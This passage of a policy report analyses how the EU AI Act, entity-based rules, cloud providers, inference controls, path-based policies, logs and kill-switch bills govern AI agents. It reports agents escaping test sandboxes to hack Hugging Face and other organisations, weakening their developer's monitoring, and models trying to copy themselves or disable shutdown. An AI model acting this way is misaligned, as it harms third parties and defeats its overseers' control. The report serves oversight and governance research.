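The last column shows what changes if the firm switches to the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The developer keeps the basic duties but no longer has to test for systemic risks or report serious incidents, unless the Commission designates the model. The duties of the firm and the hotel chain stay the same.

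The applicants lose little from the switch, because discrimination is not among the four risks that developers must always assess, so the larger model's developer might not have examined it either. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which language models that screened CVs disadvantaged candidates by gender and race. They worry that if regulators treat such bias as a deployment problem, nobody will examine it at the stage where the developer could most effectively correct it.

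Other people could suffer greater harm. An agent that cannot find an applicant's employment history might try to break into a website that holds it, much as OpenAI's agent did when it could not find Australian health statistics. The tests for hacking and loss of control are relevant to that danger, but the smaller model's developer does not have to run them.

The Act also divides supervision. The AI Office supervises the model's developer, while national authorities supervise the small firm and the hotel chain. If the developer had built the office agent itself, the AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the agent under the amended Act, and national authorities would still supervise the hotel chain. A single regulator could then compare the developer's tests of the model with its claims about the agent.

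The high-risk duties in this example do not apply until December 2027. If the hotel chain ranks its applicants before then, EU data protection law still applies, including its rules on automated decisions.

### Where the law fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act covers agents but fits them poorly, because its duties suit products that change little after sale. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. They describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance by weighing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. There is no single correct list of tenants, and the same is true of ranking 400 applicants for a receptionist job.

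They consider the Act's robustness requirement more promising, because it concerns how stable a system's behaviour is as conditions change. But the Act explains robustness mainly through backup systems and fail-safe plans. It also requires a way to stop a high-risk system safely, which is of limited use once an agent has done something irreversible, such as the hotel chain's agent sending rejection emails.

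The spread of responsibility across companies has been called the "many-hands problem". If the hiring agent wrongly rejects every applicant who has taken a career break, the cause could be the model's training, the firm's instructions, a tool that extracts dates from CVs, or the hotel chain's settings. Companies must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to the system or model, but each may hold only part of the evidence.

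The Act treats the company that supplies the date tool as neither a model provider nor a system provider, and relies mainly on contracts to involve such companies. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools to have a written agreement specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. A firm with 12 employees may struggle to negotiate much information or access from a frontier developer.

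Osmond and Jego go further and argue that the line between provider and deployer collapses. They describe a deployer that downloads an open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They find no clear framework for deciding who is liable for the resulting agent's actions. This overstates the gap for high-risk uses, because a company that creates an agent to sift CVs can itself become a provider, as Data Protection Report notes. The criticism is stronger for agents outside the high-risk list, where there are few duties to allocate.

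Gardhouse and colleagues also complain that regulators will see too little of what agents do after release. Companies supply most of their information before a product goes on sale and update it periodically, while an agent's tools and tasks can change at any time. Gardhouse and colleagues propose having one central body, such as the AI Office, collect the information companies already have to report, and giving regulators ongoing information about how agents behave.

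Both proposals need staff. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in six units in late 2025, and its senior technical roles paid $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AISI. METR employed 30 people who worked almost entirely on the risks of frontier agents. The comparison is rough, because the AI Office does not have to do all the testing itself. The Code gives outside evaluators a large role, and the Office's recent call for tenders included a part for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

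### What the layers can do together

Defenders of the Act can reply that critics fault each layer for leaving out what the other covers. Chapter V deals with rare but severe dangers that arise from a model's abilities, which the developer can reduce once for every product built on the model. Chapter III deals with harms that depend on the use. Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. They say, for instance, that stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works better in the model than in each agent separately.

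The system layer could also restrict agents more than its critics suggest. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace does not currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Once the high-risk duties apply, a firm could not lawfully sell such an agent for use in hiring. This restriction concerns the agent's behaviour after release and applies regardless of how much compute its model used.

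This reply is persuasive for an agent that ranks job applicants, but less so for agents with ordinary tasks. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk unless it helps decide someone's creditworthiness. An agent that searches databases and writes reports is not high-risk either. If the invoice agent pays a fraudulent supplier or the research agent breaks into a website, Chapter III imposes no duties designed to prevent it. Model-level duties may help prevent the break-in if the model is above the threshold, but they barely address the fraudulent payment.

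Under the draft guidelines, a general office agent that its seller has not clearly restricted is high-risk as a whole, because someone could use it for hiring. The seller of a specialised invoice agent on the same model would escape the high-risk duties because of that agent's narrower purpose, even though it has the same power to spend money and could do just as much damage to a customer's bank account.

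### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the Act's rules on agents is likely to concern models in a laboratory. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or possibly January. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during tests, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during tests meant to have no internet access. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

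Early reporting seems to have worked. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them about the incidents before the public knew. Australia, which had no such rules, received an email about its Medicare portal after 83 days.

The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale, and the scope of this exemption is disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

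On that reading, a developer learns only after its containment has failed that it had duties, and by then it is too late to assess the risk of failure. People familiar with the planned proceedings gave Bloomberg a different basis for them, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

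The companies could argue that Article 55 binds only providers, and that a research model that never goes on sale has no provider as the Act defines the term. OpenAI could make that argument for the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if that model was already on the market.

The Commission can fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it gained this power on 2 August 2026, after the intrusions, so it may have to show that any failure in risk assessment continued after that date. If the research exemption covers the tests, the Act's duties for models would not have applied to the agents that hacked Hugging Face, however much compute their developer had used.

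## Would regulating companies, cloud providers or running compute close the gap?

The EU's duties may not reach a research model that never goes on sale, because the Act applies them to models and the firms that market them. Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating the company, whichever models it trains, sells or keeps for its own use. They could also put duties on the cloud providers that rent out chips, or on running models as well as training them. These approaches differ in how much a regulator would learn about an agent's actions, and in which agents they would miss.

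### Supervising the company

Entity-based regulation covers a company because of features such as its revenue or research budget. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it should be the main approach to regulating frontier AI. Ball, a policy writer, had earlier called compute thresholds ineffective. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

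Lawmakers could change the amount or count only spending on computing power. They could also cover any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly what California does before it applies its revenue test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think individual models are awkward to regulate. Developers fine-tune, combine and rebuild their models all the time, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define when a changed model becomes a new one. A law aimed at the company could avoid that question by requiring regular reports on every model the company trains, stores or deploys, plus a separate report on any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

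Some dangers also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might fall below a threshold for concern, but the two could be dangerous together. Other dangers, such as a spy stealing a secret training method, need not involve any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation, because that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

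They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, since a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does later. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so financial supervisors watch the whole bank. The comparison suits an agent that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can change the model or switch off a monitor at any time. It suits an open model less well, because once people have downloaded the model, the developer has about as much control over it as a manufacturer has over a drug it has sold.

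A spending test would have covered OpenAI during the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins without anyone needing to know how much compute the company had used to train the models involved. What the regulator learned would depend on the duties the rule imposed. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options without endorsing any, including public disclosure, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. An inspector with access to OpenAI's logs might have found the Medicare break-in within days, while a regulator that relied on periodic reports could have waited months to learn of it.

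### Anthropic's mixed test

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments published in June, combines both kinds of trigger. It would cover a developer only if its models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A rich company could therefore fall outside the framework if its models were efficient enough to train with less compute. This is one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold, and Anthropic accepts that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capability.

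Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review. A regulator would learn a good deal about what a developer's models can do, but much less about what customers' agents have done.

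The rule on incidents is narrow. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic defines this much as California does, except that theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The rule probably would not have required OpenAI to report either break-in, or Anthropic to report that Claude attacked three organisations during tests.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes how the framework became the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours about any imminent risk the bill covers. In June Anthropic had listed several ways for an agency to block unsafe models, including a lawsuit, but the draft kept only the lawsuit.

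### Small firms with borrowed models

A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, a sudden split would be obvious.

Small firms are a more serious problem for entity-based rules. The 12-employee company that sells an office agent won't spend $1 billion on research, but its agent could still break into a website or pay a fraudulent supplier. Goemans and colleagues point out that several outside teams, some with few resources, have built agents that find software flaws.

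Regulating the largest developers would still partly govern small firms' products. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A law requiring the three companies behind those models to watch for attacks on computer networks would cover many agents, even if their sellers did not know about the law. But it would miss small firms that run open models on their own machines.

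Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. A second set of rules might cover the next tier of developers, if there were not too many. Beyond that, they say they "do not have any very good answer". Strict limits on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure.

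Goemans and colleagues also criticise entity-based rules because a licence requirement could protect established companies from competition and internal risk committees can become a formality. Appointing a chief risk officer would not improve an agent's behaviour if that officer never looked at the logs.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers and deployers rent their computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could therefore help AI regulators as banks help authorities fight money laundering. Providers would check who their customers are, keep records, verify customers' claims about their work, and refuse service to those who break the rules. They would also help protect models from theft.

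How well this works depends on what a provider can observe. The table follows Heim and colleagues' account of companies that rent out hardware.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes, though a customer can fake much of it | Who is renting |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | The most compute the customer could have used |
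| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether a large job looks like training or running a model |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and the particular model | Normally no | What the job is for |

These records are good evidence of a very large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 26,000 H100 chips for 90 days at half their top speed, and few customers rent anything on that scale.

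They are poor evidence of what an agent is doing. AISI let its hacking agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, that takes:

1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 5 × 10^7 tokens = 7 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 at half speed could do that much arithmetic in about four hours. A customer-service agent that used 50,000 tokens on each of 1,000 customers would need the same amount. The provider would charge the same for both jobs and would have little reason to look at either.

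Even large jobs are hard to classify reliably. Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI jobs among ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but the researchers who tested it had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a real data centre. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs that someone should have reported. Software with 95% accuracy would probably catch nine or ten of them, but would also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could split the work among several providers, as criminals split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

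### Privacy and encryption

Providers could learn more by reading their customers' code and data, but they design their services so that they normally can't. A hospital would not put patient records on a rented machine if the machine's owner routinely looked through them. "Confidential computing" goes further by running a job in isolated, protected hardware, which can hide the job's code and data from the provider even while it runs.

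Heim and colleagues hope the same technology could help regulators. For instance, the hardware could produce a proof that a customer had run a particular safety test, without revealing the model or the data. This needed more research when they wrote in 2024, and someone would still have to require customers to supply the proof.

Goemans and colleagues suggest combining several weak signals. When a cloud company hosts the model, software could scan for narrow signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen, and keep the relevant records only if it found some. A sudden rise in the customer's compute use would be another reason to look closer, unless the customer's known business explained it. Identity checks help because a security company testing its client's network and a criminal attacking the same network may run nearly identical jobs.

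They doubt that monitoring on this scale would be legal or commercially viable. Nobody knows whether misuse will require enough compute to stand out, and in the example above it would not.

### Cutting off a customer

Cloud providers already suspend accounts, and Heim and colleagues consider this highly practical. Stopping a single model or agent is much harder, because the provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running. If a hospital group's appointments agent began cancelling urgent scans, the group's cloud provider could close the account, but that might also take down other hospital services. The provider could also slow the suspect job during an investigation, but it would first have to identify that job.

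The largest cloud companies are not neutral either. Google trains its own models, and Heim and colleagues note the close ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. The researchers would apply the same duties to a company that supplies its own computing. That would stop a developer from escaping the rules by building its own data centre, but the company would be checking its own conduct.

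American rules have so far focused on the customer's identity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the proposal would also have allowed restrictions on malicious hackers' access to American cloud services. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted. Another law firm, Pillsbury, describes a rule on AI chip exports that calls for information about the buyer's identity checks and about remote customers in China, Russia and several other countries.

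The government went further with Anthropic in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a letter to the company required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. The letter left cloud companies unsure when giving a customer access to a model would count as an export. These measures mostly depend on nationality or location rather than on an agent's conduct.

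A person who runs an open model on private hardware has no cloud account for anyone to check or close. A small cluster of 16 H100s is enough to run many copies of a model. Sales records might show who bought the chips, but not what the agents running on them did.

### Twenty ways to control a running model

Rules on inference would apply while the model is running, which is when an agent acts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed twenty mechanisms that such rules could use. Six monitor a running model, for example by recording who sent a request and how much computing it took. Seven help verify those records or show which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce limits, for example on a model's outputs, an agent's actions or the number of requests a customer may send, and include one that shuts the model off.

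Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, began with 27 candidates. He kept those with support in both academic research and the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon, and merged any that overlapped. He then rated how ready each one was.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major company already sells or uses the underlying technology | 15 |
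| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 |

It is encouraging that fifteen of the twenty received the top rating, but the standard for that rating is low. Companies built many of these tools for billing or to prevent abuse, and a regulator would need stronger guarantees that the records were complete and had not been falsified. One of the fifteen, the reporting of capability tests, gets the top rating only when companies report their own results without outside confirmation.

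Ansari therefore asked whether each mechanism would work against someone trying to defeat it. He considered developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each with low, medium or high capability. The table gives his results for users and deployers.

| Opponent's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
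| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A state that runs a model on its own servers can remove the meters, filters and limits that a commercial service would impose. Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective. One of the three is a limit on the number of requests. That rating seems too high, since a state that never uses a commercial service has no reason to obey the service's limits.

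These ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, checked the readiness of seven mechanisms. He agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.74 if one-step differences counted as partial agreement and 0.53 if they counted as disagreement. With only seven items, changing a single rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13.

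Nobody repeated the ratings against opponents, so counts such as 9 out of 20 are rough. The zero is easier to trust because it follows from who owns the machines. Ansari also relied on keyword searches of the companies' documents, and his readiness ratings describe commercial services as of May 2026.

### What rules on inference would add

Most deployers are not hostile states, and a clinic that rents a hosted model has little reason to sabotage its own records. For such customers, inference rules could give a regulator more information about an agent's actions than company reports or cloud bills. A log might show that the agent cancelled a scan at 2.30 on a Tuesday, which instruction it was following and whether a person approved the change, but an investigator would still have to ask the clinic whether the agent had permission.

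A law that relied only on the amount of inference compute would do worse. It would treat the hacking agent and the customer-service agent above the same way. Ansari also warns that more efficient methods would make a fixed inference threshold outdated, as they do a training threshold.

Ansari finds that cloud platforms that host models are best placed to use these mechanisms. Ten of the twenty could serve as their main tools, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for an industry that regulates itself. Google's platform, for example, keeps prompts and responses for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, for 60 days, regardless of the developer's own retention policy. A host can do this because it runs the model as well as the hardware.

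Monitoring every request would be much more intrusive than monitoring training runs. Ansari considers it legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and how much of it privacy law allows is unsettled. The companies also build similar tools in different ways, so a rule that simply required "output filtering" would produce different protection on each service.

People who retrain a model can remove safeguards that depend on its learned behaviour. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or account suspension, can still work after retraining if someone else runs the service. A person who runs the model on private hardware controls both the model and any safeguards outside it.

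### Combining the layers

Goemans and colleagues sort rules beyond the model into four kinds: entity, cloud, system and agent governance. Ansari's mechanisms span more than one kind. For example, recording a customer's use of compute is cloud governance, and limiting an agent's actions is agent governance.

| Kind of governance | Whom or what it addresses | What a regulator could learn about agents | Main gap |
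|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Companies that develop or deploy AI | What large companies find and report across all their models | Small firms and open models that others run |
| Cloud | Companies that supply computing or host models | Who the customer is and how much it runs; more if the provider hosts the model | Private hardware and encrypted jobs |
| System | Companies that build products on models | How a model performs with a particular scaffold and tools | Finding the few important products among thousands |
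| Agent | Delegation to agents and dealings between them | Which agent acted, for whom and within what limits | Operators who ignore the rules |

Goemans and colleagues would ask for capability tests and safeguards from firms whose products are much more capable than their base models, especially in coding, cyber-security and AI research. They would not put the burdens of frontier safety on every firm that builds a language app. This would fill part of the gap that a spending test leaves, because a small firm could have duties if its agent was unusually powerful. But the regulator would first have to find the firm, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

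Some critics think these extra layers of regulation are unnecessary because the base model still limits what an agent can do. Goemans and colleagues reply that capability gains made outside the model put dangerous abilities within more people's reach. They add that strengthening the rules for models may achieve less as those gains grow.

The reply is convincing for tasks, such as some kinds of hacking, where scaffolds and extra inference compute can account for much of the difference between models. Where the base model still limits performance, the critics' argument supports close supervision of the few companies that train frontier models. Entity-based rules could provide that supervision, so the critics have less reason to oppose them than the other layers.

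Goemans and colleagues also answer the complaint that their alternatives are premature and would create an inefficient patchwork. They accept that some may prove impossible, but think governments should prepare them before rules for models have clearly failed. That is a good argument for research and trials, but a weaker one for making every cloud company monitor its customers now, while the legal and technical problems are unsolved.

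Because any of these layers can fail, they also recommend measures that make an attack harder to carry out, such as an American plan to require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence even if the agent that designed it ran on an open model in a private house.

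## Which rules apply to an agent's actions directly?

A rule can apply directly to what an agent does, much as a check on DNA orders applies to the order. Its duties can begin when someone gives an agent a permission, or when the agent takes a certain action or causes harm. Under such a rule, a clinic's agent would need approval to cancel an urgent scan whether its model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

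### Permissions and human approval

The simplest rule limits what an agent can access. An agent without access to the payment system cannot pay a fraudulent supplier, unless it finds a way in. A looser rule lets the agent prepare the payment but requires a person to approve it. The deployer is mainly responsible for following both rules, because it sets the agent's permissions.

The main official example is Singapore's framework for agentic AI. The digital ministry's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and decide when a person must approve its actions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the actions needing approval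 as high-stakes or irreversible, and adds that companies should regularly audit whether human oversight works. Under this approach, a clinic's agent could read the calendar but would need a receptionist's approval to give a patient's scan appointment to someone else.

Singapore updated the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new case studies cover agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that companies should pair audits with automated monitoring to support human reviewers.

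Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. However, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, and that the guidance covers companies that buy agents as well as companies that build them. A company can therefore ignore the guidance without penalty until an agent harms someone, who might then cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

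Approval rules fail when there are too many requests. If a company's agents propose 2,000 actions a day and a careful review takes one minute, the reviews take 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in a working day. Reviewers will start approving actions without reading them. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that a person judging a single action may not see that earlier steps have already broken a rule. They propose using software to select the few actions that need human review and show the reviewer the steps that led to them. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that builds such software.

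Staufer and colleagues found that command-line coding agents asked users for approval before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Two of the five browser agents in their index, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun.

A permission can also become dangerous after the deployer grants it. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes an email tool for agents called postmark-mcp, which worked properly for fifteen releases. Its supplier then added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker. The change reached hundreds of organisations without altering their agents' permissions.

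Lawmakers could also use permissions to decide which agents face stricter rules. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren discusses a proposal to treat any highly autonomous agent as high-risk under EU law, whatever field it works in. She would also consider whether the agent can act long after receiving its instructions and which tools it can use, since access to a search engine is much less dangerous than access to a bank account. Such a rule could cover the invoice-paying agent that the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out.

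### Harm from permitted steps

Limits on single actions can miss harm that builds up over several. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. It may not spend more than $100 on one purchase without approval, or more than $250 in a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

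| Purchase | Amount | Within the $100 limit? | Total for the day | Within the $250 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 | Yes | $90 | Yes |
| Second | $90 | Yes | $180 | Yes |
| Third | $90 | Yes | $270 | No |

Software that checks each purchase separately approves all three. Making the check more accurate would not help, because no single purchase contains evidence of the violation. The software has to remember what the agent has already spent and apply this test before each purchase:

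amount already spent + proposed purchase ≤ $250

The test allows the first two purchases and stops the third, since $180 + $90 = $270.

Now suppose the company has two purchasing agents, wants to spend no more than $250 a day in total, and mistakenly gives each agent its own $250 limit. Each agent makes two purchases of $90. Each has spent $180, which is within its limit, but the company has spent $360. To prevent this, the software has to count both agents' spending toward a single $250 limit.

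Even a shared total can fail if the agents act at the same time. If the company has spent $130 and both agents propose a $90 purchase, each check may calculate a new total of $220 and approve the purchase, bringing the actual total to $310. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's system can miss some violations when many agents act at once, because its shared record takes time to update. Stricter coordination would fix this but slow the agents down.

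Kaptein and colleagues call rules of this kind policies on paths, where a path is the ordered list of steps an agent has taken on a task. Each policy uses four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes to take next, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The policy then gives the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break the rule. In the example, the daily spending policy gives 0 for the first two purchases and 1 for the third. Ordinary access permissions are a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action.

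The same method can prevent leaks. A sales agent may need to read a customer database and email people outside the company, but emailing an outsider just after reading confidential records could leak them. A policy can track the most sensitive data the agent has opened and block external email if its sensitivity is above a certain level.

Kaptein and colleagues also describe a financial firm that keeps its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. The advisory agent opens a file on a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent uses only its own permissions, but together they may pass confidential information to the trading side. Software can detect this only if it has access to both agents' paths.

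An action may fall under many policies at once, and the chance of breaking at least one rises with their number. If 50 independent policies each give a 2% chance of a violation, the combined chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The software might then block an action even though the risk under each policy is small. Kaptein and colleagues admit that the probabilities are not yet reliable, so a score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance of a violation. They attribute this to a shortage of records of agents' work in which violations are labelled.

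Path checks also depend on good records. If one agent uses several accounts, the software may calculate several small totals instead of one large one. An agent that writes and runs its own code can take many actions that the software records as one step. Kurady and colleagues add that a check cannot recover evidence that an earlier step deleted. Some rules also require judgement, such as whether an error in an insurance application is important. If a second language model makes that judgement, it may repeat the first one's mistake.

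Neither paper tests how often these failures happen, and the purchasing example is invented. But some experimental evidence shows that combining models can be dangerous. Nugteren cites a study that paired two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately.

Deployed controls cover little of this. Lotfi and Karim find that most runtime guards check one action at a time and that current enforcement generally covers a single agent. In their example, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each for a good reason, until together they violate the required observation period. A deployer that buys an agent as an online service may also receive only its logs, which can be used to detect a violation but not to prevent it.

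### Records and identifiers

A log records an agent's actions, and an identifier shows a website or another agent which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. Deployers would usually keep the logs, and the companies that build or host agents would supply the identifiers.

EU law includes some rules that apply directly to an agent's actions. High-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs once the postponed duties apply. Transparency rules already require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Nugteren reports that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, if a provider cannot reliably tell when its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such interaction is likely. Rules are weaker elsewhere. Lotfi and Karim say that agent identifiers and activity logs are neither standardised nor mandatory.

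The 2025 AI Agent Index shows what companies disclosed without such requirements. The table covers the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied.

| What the public documents showed | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Stable technical details that let websites identify the agent | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
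| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |
| No stated default practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a missing document does not prove that a safeguard was missing. Some products have probably changed since. But the index had no information for 135 of its 240 safety entries, which suggests that voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps in what regulators and customers know.

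Six agents were hard to identify because they presented their web traffic as if it came from an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed each request, which let websites check the signature against a public key that OpenAI had published. A valid signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that the customer had authority to make it.

Identity can also get lost when agents delegate work. Suppose a clinic's agent sends a scheduling company's agent a request to free up a slot, and that agent sends a hospital's agent a request to cancel a scan. Under A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, the hospital's agent receives only the identity of the scheduling company's agent, not which clinic started the process or whether a doctor approved it. Lotfi and Karim point out that technical standards for signed chains of delegation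 already exist, but that agent protocols make them optional.

Complete logs do not always show who was at fault. Nugteren cites a 2025 study of failures in groups of agents, in which the best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure in 15% to 30% of cases. An operator who intends to commit a crime will also not keep honest records. Detailed logs create a privacy risk too, because they can contain the same medical or financial data that the rules are meant to protect.

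### Switching agents off

A shutdown rule requires a company to be able to stop an agent that other controls have failed to restrain. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

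Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response to a covered incident, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, both well below the figures in California's law. The bill also covers some conduct that has harmed nobody, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with a lawful shutdown or changing its safety restrictions without permission. That last category might include what OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's monitoring.

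A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The bill responds to conduct, but it covers only companies above a certain size. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices, to develop, and the company must earn at least $500 million a year from it. A 12-employee firm that sells an office agent would have no duties. The developer of the underlying model might have duties, which could include suspending the firm's account.

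The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could be a serious gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the bill would not have covered that break-in, which immediately preceded the bill. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI lost control of the environment when its agents escaped.

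An off switch cannot stop an open model running on someone else's machine. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Turning off a widely used model could also do harm if hospitals or power companies depend on it, so the Secretary would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the system down or moving users to an earlier version.

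Deployers need a way to stop their own agents too. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents that could run autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer could stop one agent only by stopping all of them.

### Liability after harm

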